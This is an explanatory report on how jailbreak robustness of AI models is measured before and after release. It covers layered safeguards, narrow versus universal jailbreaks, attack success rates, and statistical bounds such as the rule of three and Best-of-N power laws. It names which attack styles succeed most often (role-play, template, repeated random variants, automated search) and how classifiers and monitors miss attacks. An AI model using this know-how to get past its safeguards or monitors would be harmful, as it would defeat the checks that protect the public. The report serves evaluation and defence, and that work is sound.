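# Jailbreak Robustness Before and After Release: What Red Teams Estimate and What the Public Finds

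## What a jailbreak robustness figure measures

Developers train large AI models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give that help anyway. Before releasing a new model, a developer tries to estimate how hard it will be to jailbreak. It publishes the results in a system card, the report on the model's safety tests that comes out at release. After release, anyone with an account can try to jailbreak the model. Quite often the developer has reported few or no successful attacks, and outsiders report some within days.

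Claude Fable 5, a recent case, was released on 9 June 2026 with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Three days later the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round those safeguards. Anthropic still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and Willison (2026), who blogs about software and AI, noted that the company classed the Amazon finding as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Both claims can be true, because the Amazon researchers got the model to do something its safeguards normally block, while Anthropic was counting only techniques that open up a wide range of forbidden help. Some of the gap between results before and after release comes from such differences in counting and some from weaknesses the testers missed, and nobody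 can separate the two without knowing what each number includes.

### The layers of defence

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests. Safety classifiers are separate automated systems that check the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and block exchanges that look harmful. Developers also take slower measures, such as searching past conversations for patterns of misuse and restricting or banning the accounts responsible. Anthropic also lists access controls among its safeguards, and OpenAI reserves its most sensitive capabilities for vetted customers.

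OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how these pieces fit together in GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models the company launched that July. As the model writes, classifiers monitor its activations, the numbers computed inside the network. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text while a separate check determines whether to block it. A fast classifier also scans every conversation for biology and cybersecurity content. Anything it flags goes to a second model, which compares the content with a list of threats and blocks anything in the high-risk part. Accounts that cross set risk thresholds get a deeper review, which can lead to a ban.

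An attacker who gets a model to stop refusing must still get its answer past any other safeguards. Anthropic measured the difference on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, using 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. Against the model alone, 86 per cent succeeded, compared with 4.4 per cent when classifiers guarded it. OpenAI ran a similar test on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, using the best universal jailbreak that its own automated search had found. The jailbroken model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks with blocking switched off, 10.0 per cent with the safeguards running, and none after OpenAI strengthened them. Because OpenAI already knew of this attack when it built the extra defences, the last result shows that they stopped this attack but doesn't measure how often undiscovered ones would succeed.

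The layers' combined protection depends on whether they fail on the same inputs. If one attack in ten gets past the refusals and one in ten gets past the classifiers, one in a hundred gets past both, provided the failures are independent. However, a disguise that gets an attack past the refusals may well get it past a classifier trained on similar examples. OpenAI says it trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards".

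Account bans do little to stop someone who needs only one answer. But Anthropic expects the attackers it worries about most to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, and each suspicious query adds to the evidence against the account. A test made of isolated prompts cannot measure the effect of bans, and testers invited by the developer presumably don't worry much about losing their accounts. A successful jailbreak in such a test shows that the model and its classifiers failed, but not how long a real attacker could have continued before being banned.

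### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

Suppose a developer forbids its cooking assistant to discuss cakes, and we have a list of a hundred cake questions it should refuse. One user discovers that the assistant will reveal the oven temperature for a lemon sponge if the question is part of a story about a lighthouse. This jailbreak is narrow, because the assistant still refuses the other 99 questions when they are put into the same story. Another user finds a universal jailbreak, a fixed opening paragraph that gets the assistant to answer almost any question on the list. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes a universal jailbreak as something "like a recipe".

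Developers concentrate on universal jailbreaks because they think serious harm takes many steps. OpenAI argues that a useful cyberattack requires dozens to hundreds of turns with the model, so an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each turn would spend more effort and get worse results. This seems right for long projects, but the argument is weaker when a single answer can do damage, for instance by exposing a grave flaw in widely used software. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks lets assessors raise the rating of a narrow technique for that reason.

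Where narrow ends and universal begins is a matter of convention, and the conventions differ a good deal:

- Anthropic's safeguards plan worries about techniques that extract detailed answers to the majority of questions within a domain.
- FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).
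- In a bounty on an early version of its classifiers, Anthropic asked for answers to all ten of its forbidden queries with a single jailbreak.
- OpenAI's outside testers on GPT-5.6 used "multiple examples" as a first filter, before longer trials.

A technique that works on six requests out of ten is universal under the majority rule and passes OpenAI's first filter, but FAR.AI would not count it, and it would not have won a universal jailbreak award in the bounty. "No universal jailbreak found" therefore means different things at different developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading breadth in steps instead. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the lowest grade goes to a technique that works on one action or target, and the highest to one that carries over to unrelated kinds of attack without redesign.

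Anthropic also recognises minor jailbreaks. As a safety margin, it sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a user who gets one of these through has beaten the classifier without obtaining anything very dangerous. Anthropic puts all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June in this group. The company is judging its own product, but the category is reasonable. It also means that an outsider's count of jailbreaks can differ from the developer's even when they agree about what happened.

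### Five parts of every figure

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. Until there is one, a reader has to examine the five things that go into each figure.

1. The system under test. This may be the bare model, the model behind its classifiers, or the whole product with account monitoring. OpenAI's standard jailbreak evaluation for GPT-5.6 attacks the model without the full set of production safeguards, so it measures one layer.
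2. The attackers. A red team is a group of people or programs with the task of attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses. Developers also run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that yields detailed biological information. Its participants may not publish what they find without permission, even after the company has fixed it, so the public record probably lacks some successes.
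3. Their access and feedback. An ordinary user sees an answer or a refusal. Grey-box access lets a tester see some of the internals too, such as the classifiers' decisions. The outside testers of GPT-5.6 could read the reasoning of the safety monitor as it judged their messages, which is a great help in working out what to change next.
4. Their effort, in attempts, hours, money or computing time. The total attacking effort that a system has faced is its exposure.
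5. The standard of success: which requests count, how many of them must succeed, and who or what judges the answers.

Changing any one of these can turn a good result into a bad one. Davies reported that his tests broke every system, but the defences of some models still improved. The time needed to break them rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, about a fortyfold increase.

Jailbreak results for a single model can differ widely, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran an automated search for jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, attacked the model before launch, and FAR.AI published a test of it three weeks after the system card came out.

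| Test | System | Attackers and access | Effort | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated search | Model with safeguards | OpenAI's own search programs | Over 700,000 GPU hours | Share of CyberGym tasks solved using the best jailbreak found | 10%, then 0% after fixes |
| UK AISI | Model with safeguards, revised between rounds | Government testers with grey-box access | Often only hours per jailbreak | A universal jailbreak for cyber requests | Found in every round before launch |
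| FAR.AI | Model with safeguards | Programs and experts combining over 60 public techniques | 1,500 attacks | Success on over three quarters of requests in a domain | None found |

Taken alone, the FAR.AI row suggests a system that is very hard to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol above $14,000, assuming the attacker uses the same methods. The UK AISI row suggests a system that skilled people can break within a few hours. The two results are compatible because the tests differed. FAR.AI deliberately used only basic, publicly documented techniques, while the government testers were free to invent new ones and could read the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI had also worked to fix the vulnerabilities UK AISI reported before FAR.AI published its results. With so many differences, the comparison cannot show which mattered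 most. It does suggest that the FAR.AI result is a guide to what a casual attacker can do but a poor guide to what an expert can do. UK AISI expected further red teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

### Per attempt, per request, per system

The most common robustness figure is the attack success rate, a term that can refer to several different quantities. One of these is the success rate per attempt. If a tester tries each of 100 attack wordings once on each of 100 forbidden requests, and 100 of the 10,000 attempts succeed, that rate is 1 per cent.

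The same attempts on the same system can support different conclusions, depending on how success is counted. Of the 100 requests, 70 never produced forbidden help, 20 produced it once each, and 10 produced it eight times each, so the success rate per request is 30 per cent. If the standard is a single success anywhere, the system is broken. If the best single wording worked on six of the 100 requests, and a universal jailbreak must work on a majority of them, the developer could truthfully announce that the tester had found no universal jailbreak.

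The 1 per cent figure is also not enough to calculate the 30 per cent figure. If the hundred successes had been spread at random across the requests, about 63 requests would have had at least one. In the example, the successes cluster on a few weak spots, a pattern that only a record of the individual attempts can show.

Published research mixes these quantities up. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study in which Huang and colleagues had reported 89 per cent success for their own jailbreak method and 31 per cent for a rival, both against the same model. The new method had 392 responses per request to choose from, and the rival had one. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues then put 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak,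 to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. Chu and colleagues, who wrote the requests, had measured 31 per cent with one try each. The two teams used different automated judges, so the gap is approximate, but it is large enough to show how much an attacker can gain from repetition alone.

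Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same message can fail once and work a minute later. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes running each attack many times, each time from a fresh start, and recording its success rate. This distinguishes attacks that work reliably from those that succeeded by chance.

Even two figures of the same type can mislead if the judging is poor. Some of those 160 supposedly harmful requests were innocuous, including one for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it is not a safety failure. Automated judges also make mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems each fail on half the requests, and a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time on each reports failure rates of 60 per cent for the first and 46 per cent for the second, because it tends to err towards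 "harmful" on the first and "harmless" on the second.

Exposure matters most when the success rate is very low. If a weakness can be exploited on one attempt in 100,000, the tester in the invented example, with 10,000 attempts, would most likely never see it. If the public made ten million attempts of the same quality after release, about a hundred would succeed.

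## What developers measure before release

A developer has to decide whether a model is ready before the public has attacked it. The developer has a few weeks, computing power, its own red team and any outsiders it invites. OpenAI combined several kinds of test for GPT-5.6, each of which omits something attackers can do after release.

Some of the safety figures in the GPT-5.6 card mainly describe ordinary use. OpenAI took past conversations with the previous model, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. This is a reasonable forecast of what ordinary users will see, but most of them aren't trying to break the model, so it doesn't measure how often a determined attacker would succeed.

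### Fixed attack sets

The simplest test of a model under attack uses a fixed attack set. The tester prepares a list of attacks in advance, runs it unchanged against each model, and measures the share that the model refuses. Anthropic's 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts were one such set. The test is inexpensive and easy to repeat on every new version. But the attacks don't change in response to the model's answers, while a real attacker mostly works by revising the prompt after a refusal.

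The result also depends heavily on where the attacks came from. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a fixed set of prompts, which OpenAI collected by having automated attackers try to jailbreak its earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8 per cent of the high-risk biology prompts, while Astra, the flagship model that followed GPT-5.6 in September, refused 97.3 per cent. On the cybersecurity prompts, Sol refused 59.0 per cent and Astra refused 91.5 per cent.

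These numbers do not measure how much more robust Astra is than the older models. If a teacher makes this year's exam out of the questions that last year's class got wrong, this year's class will probably do better even if it knows no more, because nobody has looked for the questions that it gets wrong. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in the card, explaining that low scores for the older models are expected. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had put the two cybersecurity figures side by side without that warning.

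The way OpenAI built the set provides better evidence of improvement. Half the prompts in each category came from a held-out attacker, one that had supplied no training data for Astra. OpenAI reports the two halves together, but Astra failed on only 8.5 per cent of the cybersecurity prompts, so even if every failure fell in the held-out half, it refused 83 per cent of that half. Astra therefore did more than memorise the attacks in its training data. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is still unfair because OpenAI designed the whole set to break older models.

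OpenAI reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of 88.4 to 94.4 for Astra's cybersecurity score. The width implies a set of a few hundred prompts. The interval accounts for random variation from sampling those prompts rather than similar ones, but not for new kinds of attack that people might invent.

A model can also score well by refusing too much. OpenAI suspects that this explains some of the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, a small model that refused 87.5 per cent of the same cybersecurity attacks, while the larger GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8 per cent. A refusal rate is easier to interpret next to a rate for harmless requests, and OpenAI gives both for GPT-5.6's biology training. GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3 per cent of the most severe prompts, down from 95.8 per cent for GPT-5.5, but the share of harmless biology requests that it didn't refuse rose from 91.7 to 98.9 per cent. OpenAI had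 accepted a little more risk in exchange for a much more useful model.

### A shared attack set

Developers mostly write their own attack sets, so one company's refusal rate cannot be compared with another's. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, is trying to build a common test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports the test's first complete run, on eight open-weight models, which anyone can download.

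The team ran about 12,000 public test prompts on twelve models and kept those that at least two models had answered unsafely. It ranked these by how many models had answered safely, and two people then chose 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, or 264 in all. Most models normally handle the chosen requests well, but the requests can draw out harmful responses. The team then gave the eight models under test each request in its plain form and rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. An automated judge decided which responses were unsafe. The team implemented twelve techniques but dropped one from the results because the judge couldn't handle it.

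Unsafe responses rose from 11.08 per cent on the plain requests to 18.65 per cent under attack. This may seem a small effect for a set of jailbreaks, but the average hides a lot:

- For violent crime, the rate went from 1.56 to 16.67 per cent, and for indiscriminate weapons from 3.65 to 17.85 per cent. Models refuse these requests most reliably when someone asks plainly, so a jailbreak has more refusals to remove.
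- For sexual content, the rate fell from 20.31 to 17.67 per cent.
- Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7 per cent of the time. Attacks that disguise the text, for example by encoding it, were among a group that managed only 12.0 to 14.9 per cent.
- The three smaller models became about 21 percentage points less safe on average. Three of the larger ones, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it.

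An attacker who knows that role-play works best can beat the average success rate by starting there, and one who tries several techniques in turn on the same request should do better still.

The models that appeared to get safer under attack are harder to explain. They may have detected the jailbreaks and refused, or failed to process the rewritten requests, or the judge may have misinterpreted their answers. Maple and colleagues cannot distinguish these possibilities from their data.

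The judge is a serious weakness of the benchmark. When the team compared it with human labels on a separate sample of 859 responses, it labelled 16.4 per cent of the unsafe ones safe and 37.9 per cent of the safe ones unsafe. Those error rates cannot hold for the benchmark's own responses. A judge that flags 37.9 per cent of safe responses would report an overall unsafe rate of about 37.9 per cent even if every response were safe, and the reported rates are less than half that. Perhaps the labelled sample contained fewer plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Because the error rates differ, nobody can use the measured errors to correct the headline figures, and Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise.

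The team acknowledges that the benchmark is narrow. Every attack is a single text message using a known technique, without tools, and the panel contains no closed commercial models. The team tuned its attack settings on three models and then tested one of them, so the result may overstate that model's vulnerability. It also warns against comparing the overall rise of 7.57 points with the 19.8 points in an earlier version, which used different models, requests, attacks and judges. The benchmark measures how much well-known techniques help someone who sends one message to an open model. It doesn't test a system like GPT-5.6 behind its classifiers.

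### Attackers with a budget

OpenAI's main jailbreak test for GPT-5.6 used automated adaptive attackers, which change their attack in response to how the defence behaves. These attackers probe the model and escalate over a conversation, using strategies from OpenAI's own past red-team exercises. OpenAI ran this test without the full production safeguards.

OpenAI reports the result as a curve that shows the model's success rate for each number of attempts. The model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of getting unsafe help, the model succeeds 99 per cent of the time against one attempt, 90 per cent against ten and 37 per cent against a hundred. A curve is much more useful than a single rate because readers can look up the success rate for the number of attempts they are concerned about.

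Allowing more attempts also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly labels 1 per cent of harmless answers as harmful, a perfect model would appear to fail 63 per cent of the time when 100 attempts are allowed. OpenAI says that both the model and the judge have to hold up in every scenario when the budget is large, and it expects noisier results at those budgets. It describes its results as "directional rather than definitive", and found GPT-5.6 Sol about as robust as GPT-5.5.

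Astra did better than both on the equivalent test. OpenAI says these attackers were quite different from the ones it had used in training, so the improvement is some evidence that Astra's robustness extends to unfamiliar attacks. But the attackers were still derived from methods OpenAI's red team had thought of, and members of the public may think of others.

### Classifier recall

OpenAI separately tests its classifiers for recall, the share of harmful examples they flag. For GPT-5.6, it assembled cases its investigators particularly wanted to catch, borderline and high-risk conversations from real traffic, and synthetic examples of behaviour it had not seen in use. Experts in biology and cybersecurity checked the examples. The monitoring system as a whole flagged 94.8 per cent of the biology examples and 80.6 per cent of the cybersecurity ones.

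OpenAI also breaks these figures down by whether the system was looking at the user's prompt or at the model's response:

| Recall | Prompt | Response | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figure is higher than either part, so an exchange presumably counts as caught if the system flags the prompt, the response or both. If so, the two kinds of failure are not independent. In cybersecurity, the system misses 25.1 per cent of prompts and 20.2 per cent of responses. Independent failures would let about 5 per cent of exchanges past both checks, but 19.4 per cent get past. Checking the prompt as well as the response raises recall by less than one percentage point. In biology, independent failures would let about 1.3 per cent past both checks, but 5.2 per cent get past. Most of the cybersecurity examples that get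 past one check also get past the other, as do four or five in ten of the biology examples, so the second check adds much less protection than it would if the failures were independent.

An attacker's chance of getting past the monitor depends on the length of the attack and the attacker's skill, and can differ widely from the one in five that the cybersecurity result suggests. If the monitor had a separate 80.6 per cent chance of catching each of five harmful exchanges, all five would get through about once in 3,600 tries, so one in five overstates the risk from a long attack by someone who makes no effort to hide. It understates the risk from a skilled attacker, who could use a universal jailbreak to make the monitor fail on every exchange. The labelled examples cover only misuse that OpenAI has already seen or imagined, and an attacker with time to experiment will look for other kinds.

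Recall also leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked everything would have a recall of 100 per cent. It also depends on who decides what is harmful. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sent its own biology requests to OpenAI's models with safeguards running. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and Astra refused 82.9 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 94.8 per cent because the examples were different. Still, the gap is large enough that it is unwise to rely on a recall figure when one company has chosen the examples, checked the labels and built the classifier.

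### Searching for universal jailbreaks

In the tests described so far, OpenAI knew roughly what the attacks would look like. Automated search looks for new ones. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran programs that generate candidate jailbreaks, test them on the system and keep improving the most promising. Some of these programs were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for each success. OpenAI used 700,000 GPU hours on this search, the equivalent of running a single Nvidia A100 chip for 80 years.

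OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak on CyberGym, a demanding measure because the attacker has to get past every safeguard across hundreds of steps and still solve the task. Solving the task matters because some jailbreaks confuse the model so much that its help becomes worthless. With blocking switched off, this jailbreak lowered the model's score by less than one percentage point from the 83.6 per cent it achieved without a jailbreak.

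The least informative CyberGym result is the 0 per cent that the same attack scored after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards. Suppose a system has 40 weaknesses and a search finds one. The developer might block that exact wording, which removes one weakness, or retrain a classifier to recognise the general trick, which might remove 15. The original attack would then score 0 per cent whether 39 weaknesses remained or 25. Once a defence has been adjusted to pass a particular test, passing that test is no longer evidence of how the defence handles other attacks. Machine-learning researchers keep their test data separate from their training data for the same reason.

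A developer could learn more by repeating the search from scratch against the repaired system, with the same amount of compute, and reporting how long the next success took. OpenAI does not report this figure for GPT-5.6. It continued working with UK AISI, which kept finding universal jailbreaks in every round.

OpenAI's tests of Astra come closer to a proper experiment on this question. The company reran known jailbreaks to check that earlier fixes still worked, which software engineers call regression testing. Neither previously reported cybersecurity jailbreaks nor systematic variations on established attacks produced qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. The two results may reflect different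 standards, since helping develop an exploit is less than completing one. Even so, a reader who saw only the tests based on old attacks would have overestimated the system's robustness.

Repairing known jailbreaks is still useful, because these are the ones attackers are most likely to copy, and a good repair may block many related attacks. OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model, and says it aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. A buyer or regulator would want to know how much time and effort, which a score of zero on a repaired attack doesn't measure.

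### Hired teams

Developers also hire outsiders, because people notice things that automated search misses. Four private red-teaming organisations began work on GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026 and continued for more than a month. OpenAI gave them grey-box access, screened their jailbreaks on multiple examples and then on longer tasks, and says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

The card doesn't include how many jailbreaks the teams found, how many people took part, or how long each discovery took. OpenAI's statement that it had dealt with everything is therefore consistent with very different results. The teams could have found thirty jailbreaks in the first week and one in the last, in which case the system was probably becoming much harder to break, or they could still have been finding ten a week when the launch cut their search short.

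OpenAI prefers teams it has worked with before because they already know its policies and safeguards. This should make each hour of testing more productive, but it probably also makes the testing less varied, because people who have attacked the same company's products over several launches will tend to reuse methods that have worked. A newcomer may make little progress for most of the first week but then try something experienced testers would not have considered.

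For Astra, four private organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. This may be a big improvement on GPT-5.6, but the criteria had also changed. A qualifying jailbreak now had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid, and assessors then measured how much of its ability the jailbroken model kept. The testers may also have had less access. OpenAI mentions feedback on blocking decisions at different stages, whereas the GPT-5.6 teams could also read the safety monitor's reasoning.

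### Which results come with an effort

A rate under attack is of little use to a reader who doesn't know how hard the attackers tried. The two cards are uneven in this respect:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cybersecurity attacks, from the Astra card | 59.0% refused; rate only | 91.5% refused; rate only |
| Multi-turn attackers | Success for each number of attempts | Success for each number of attempts |
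| Automated search | Over 700,000 GPU hours; best attack cut from 10.0% to 0% | About 200,000 GPU hours for one part; new jailbreaks found and addressed |
| Hired teams | Four teams, over a month; number of findings not given | Four teams, duration not given; none met the criteria |

The row on automated search does not show that OpenAI tried less hard with Astra. The 200,000 GPU hours cover only one measured portion of the work, and they count the computing used by the model under attack but not by the attackers and their helpers. OpenAI also says that its newer attacking programs achieve more with the same computing power. One of them, GPT-Red, learned by repeatedly playing against a defending model. If attackers become more efficient, GPU hours no longer measure effort consistently over time.

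Shorter announcements tend to omit how hard the attackers worked. *Path to Astra* gives the 91.5 per cent refusal rate without any information about effort. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, OpenAI calls Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives neither a rate nor an amount of effort.

One result in the Astra card gives both the attacker's effort and the chance of success, but for indirect prompt injection rather than jailbreaking. In this attack, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5 per cent of the time against Astra and 27.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives no comparable estimate of how likely skilled people are to jailbreak either model after ten hours of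 work, or a hundred.

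## What a finding of no jailbreak can and cannot show

Four private organisations attacked Astra before its launch and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Such jailbreaks may still exist, but the result limits how easy they can be to find, and anyone who knows how many attempts the testers made can calculate that limit.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every attempt has the same probability p of succeeding, and that the attempts are independent, so the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. By convention, the 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which n failures in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

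(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05, and log 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n jailbreak attempts all fail, the success rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. A hundred failed attempts therefore rule out rates above about 3 per cent, and 10,000 rule out rates above about 3 in 10,000. To claim a rate below one in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 attempts without a success.

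The rule is familiar in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done an operation 30 times without a complication can rule out only complication rates above about one in ten.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any report of zero events how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. In a jailbreak test, thoroughness depends partly on the judge. A judge that missed one successful jailbreak in six, about as many as the MLCommons judge missed, would raise the bound from 3/n to about 3.6/n.

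Repeated attempts matter more, because n should count only attempts that differ. If a tester sends the same text a thousand times to a model that always gives the same answer, those attempts count as one. As a quick check, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. In its main experiments the ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00, so nearly every attempt produced a new response.

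### Three thousand clean hours

Human testers usually record hours rather than attempts. If jailbreaks turn up at a constant average rate, the same reasoning works, and the upper bound on that rate is 3 divided by the number of hours.

Anthropic estimated that participants in the bounty on its early classifiers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The rule of three gives an upper bound of one per 1,000 hours. Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public, who attacked it for about 3,700 hours. At the upper bound, they would find 3.7 universal jailbreaks on average. The bounty result was therefore consistent with the public finding anywhere from none to several.

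The calculation also works in reverse. In the demonstration, four participants got answers to all the questions, but Anthropic judged only one of their jailbreaks to be universal. If the true rate is r per hour, the chance of a clean 3,000 hours is e^(−3,000r):

| True rate | Chance of finding none in 3,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 1 per 3,700 hours | 44% |
| 2 per 3,700 hours | 20% |
| 4 per 3,700 hours | 4% |

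If only the universal jailbreak counts, the two results are compatible and the bounty hunters may have been a little unlucky, but if all four count, luck is a poor explanation. The comparison is only an illustration because the bounty and the demonstration used different versions of the system. The bounty version refused far more harmless queries, which probably made it harder to jailbreak too. The demonstration also asked for answers to eight questions instead of ten, and an automated grader told participants whether each answer was good enough.

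The bound of one per 1,000 hours is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the bounty's results, and the true rate is probably lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such a bound in a later prediction or decision, out of caution, can backfire. It recommends the Bayesian approach, which starts from a prior (a statement of what was already known about the rate) and updates it with the data.

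Using a "neutral" prior doesn't avoid the problem, because there are several and they give different forecasts. If each hour is treated as one trial, then after 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, two standard neutral priors give forecasts of 1.2 and 0.6 universal jailbreaks in the next 3,700 hours. Developers also now have considerable evidence on which to base a prior. For example, after UK AISI's repeated successes against GPT-5.6, a sensible prior for a similar system would give a high probability that some universal jailbreaks exist.

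Even a valid bound is rather weak once the public can use the model. If testers spend T hours without success and the public then spends E hours, the data are consistent with up to 3E/T discoveries. If the public spends a hundred times as many hours as the testers, it could find up to 300 jailbreaks. To get this figure below one, the testers would have to spend more than three times as many hours as the public, which is hardly possible before the release of a popular model.

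### Hours and people

Hours of testing are often not equally productive, though it is convenient to treat them as if they were. In Anthropic's demonstration, nobody cleared all the levels in the first five days, and then four participants did so in the last two. If total effort had been the same each day and the rate of success per hour had been constant, the chance of all four successes falling in those two days would have been less than 1 per cent. Effort may have risen, since Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day. But success also naturally comes late when people build on what they have learned, and in that case a tester's fortieth hour is more likely to produce a jailbreak than the first.

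People also differ in skill. Suppose one person in twenty can break a system within an hour and nobody else can break it at all. A developer hires 20 testers for 100 hours each. There is a 36 per cent chance that none of them can break it, in which case the developer records 2,000 hours without a jailbreak and calculates an upper bound of one jailbreak per 667 hours. Then 10,000 members of the public try for an hour each, and 500 of them succeed, or one per 20 hours. That rate is more than 30 times the upper bound because the calculation treated each hour as a separate trial, when the developer had in effect run only 20 trials, one per tester.

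Counting people instead of hours gives a more cautious estimate here. If none of 20 people succeeds, that rules out a share of capable attackers above about 14 per cent, which is consistent with the true share of 5 per cent. In Anthropic's bounty, 183 people took part, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.6 per cent per person. That bound allows up to 5.6 successful participants among the 339 people in the demonstration, compared with 3.7 discoveries when hours are the unit. Neither unit is exactly right, but readers can try both calculations if the developer reports both numbers.

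### Success after many attempts

The probability of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Anthropic's demonstration involved more than 300,000 chats. If a weakness appears once in 100,000 attempts, 300,000 attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of revealing it, while a pre-release test with 3,000 attempts would have about a 3 per cent chance.

This formula assumes a single value of p, but some requests are much harder to unblock than others. Consider two systems, each facing a list of 100 forbidden requests. On the even system, every request has a 1 per cent chance of yielding on each attempt. On the uneven one, ten requests have a 10 per cent chance and the other ninety a chance of one in 100,000. The share of requests that yield at least once is:

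| Attempts per request | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |

A test with one attempt per request could not distinguish these systems. After 100 attempts per request, the uneven system's failure rate appears to have levelled off at 10 per cent, but an attacker who can make enough attempts will succeed on almost every request.

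### Extrapolating from the successes

Real success rates vary more smoothly than in this example, and the resulting curve can be regular enough to forecast. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) attacked models by making small random changes to each request until one version worked. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asking once with no changes succeeded on 0.6 per cent of 159 harmful requests, trying up to 100 altered versions succeeded on 41 per cent, and trying up to 10,000 succeeded on 78 per cent.

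If S is the share of requests that yield within N attempts each, the results on most models roughly followed a power law:

−log S = a × N^(−b)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the type of attack. The relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so a tester can measure the success rate for small numbers of attempts and extend the line to larger ones. A line through the two published points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has b of about 0.28 and gives a success rate of 62 per cent at 1,000 attempts and 88 per cent at 100,000, although nobody checked the figure for 100,000.

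Hughes and colleagues checked forecasts over a shorter range. They fitted the line to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000 for text, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. For images and audio, they predicted the success rate at 7,200 attempts, with errors of 6.3 and 2.5 points respectively. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended up with high success rates, making those models look safer than they were.

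The power law is surprising because, for any single request, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially and so faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that the power law comes from averaging over requests of unequal difficulty. Easy requests succeed within a few attempts, so as N grows the curve depends on ever harder ones. The average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of p across requests is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. Llama 3 8B was an exception that fits this explanation. Every request succeeded within the budget, so no very hard requests remained to slow the curve, and success rose faster than a power law.

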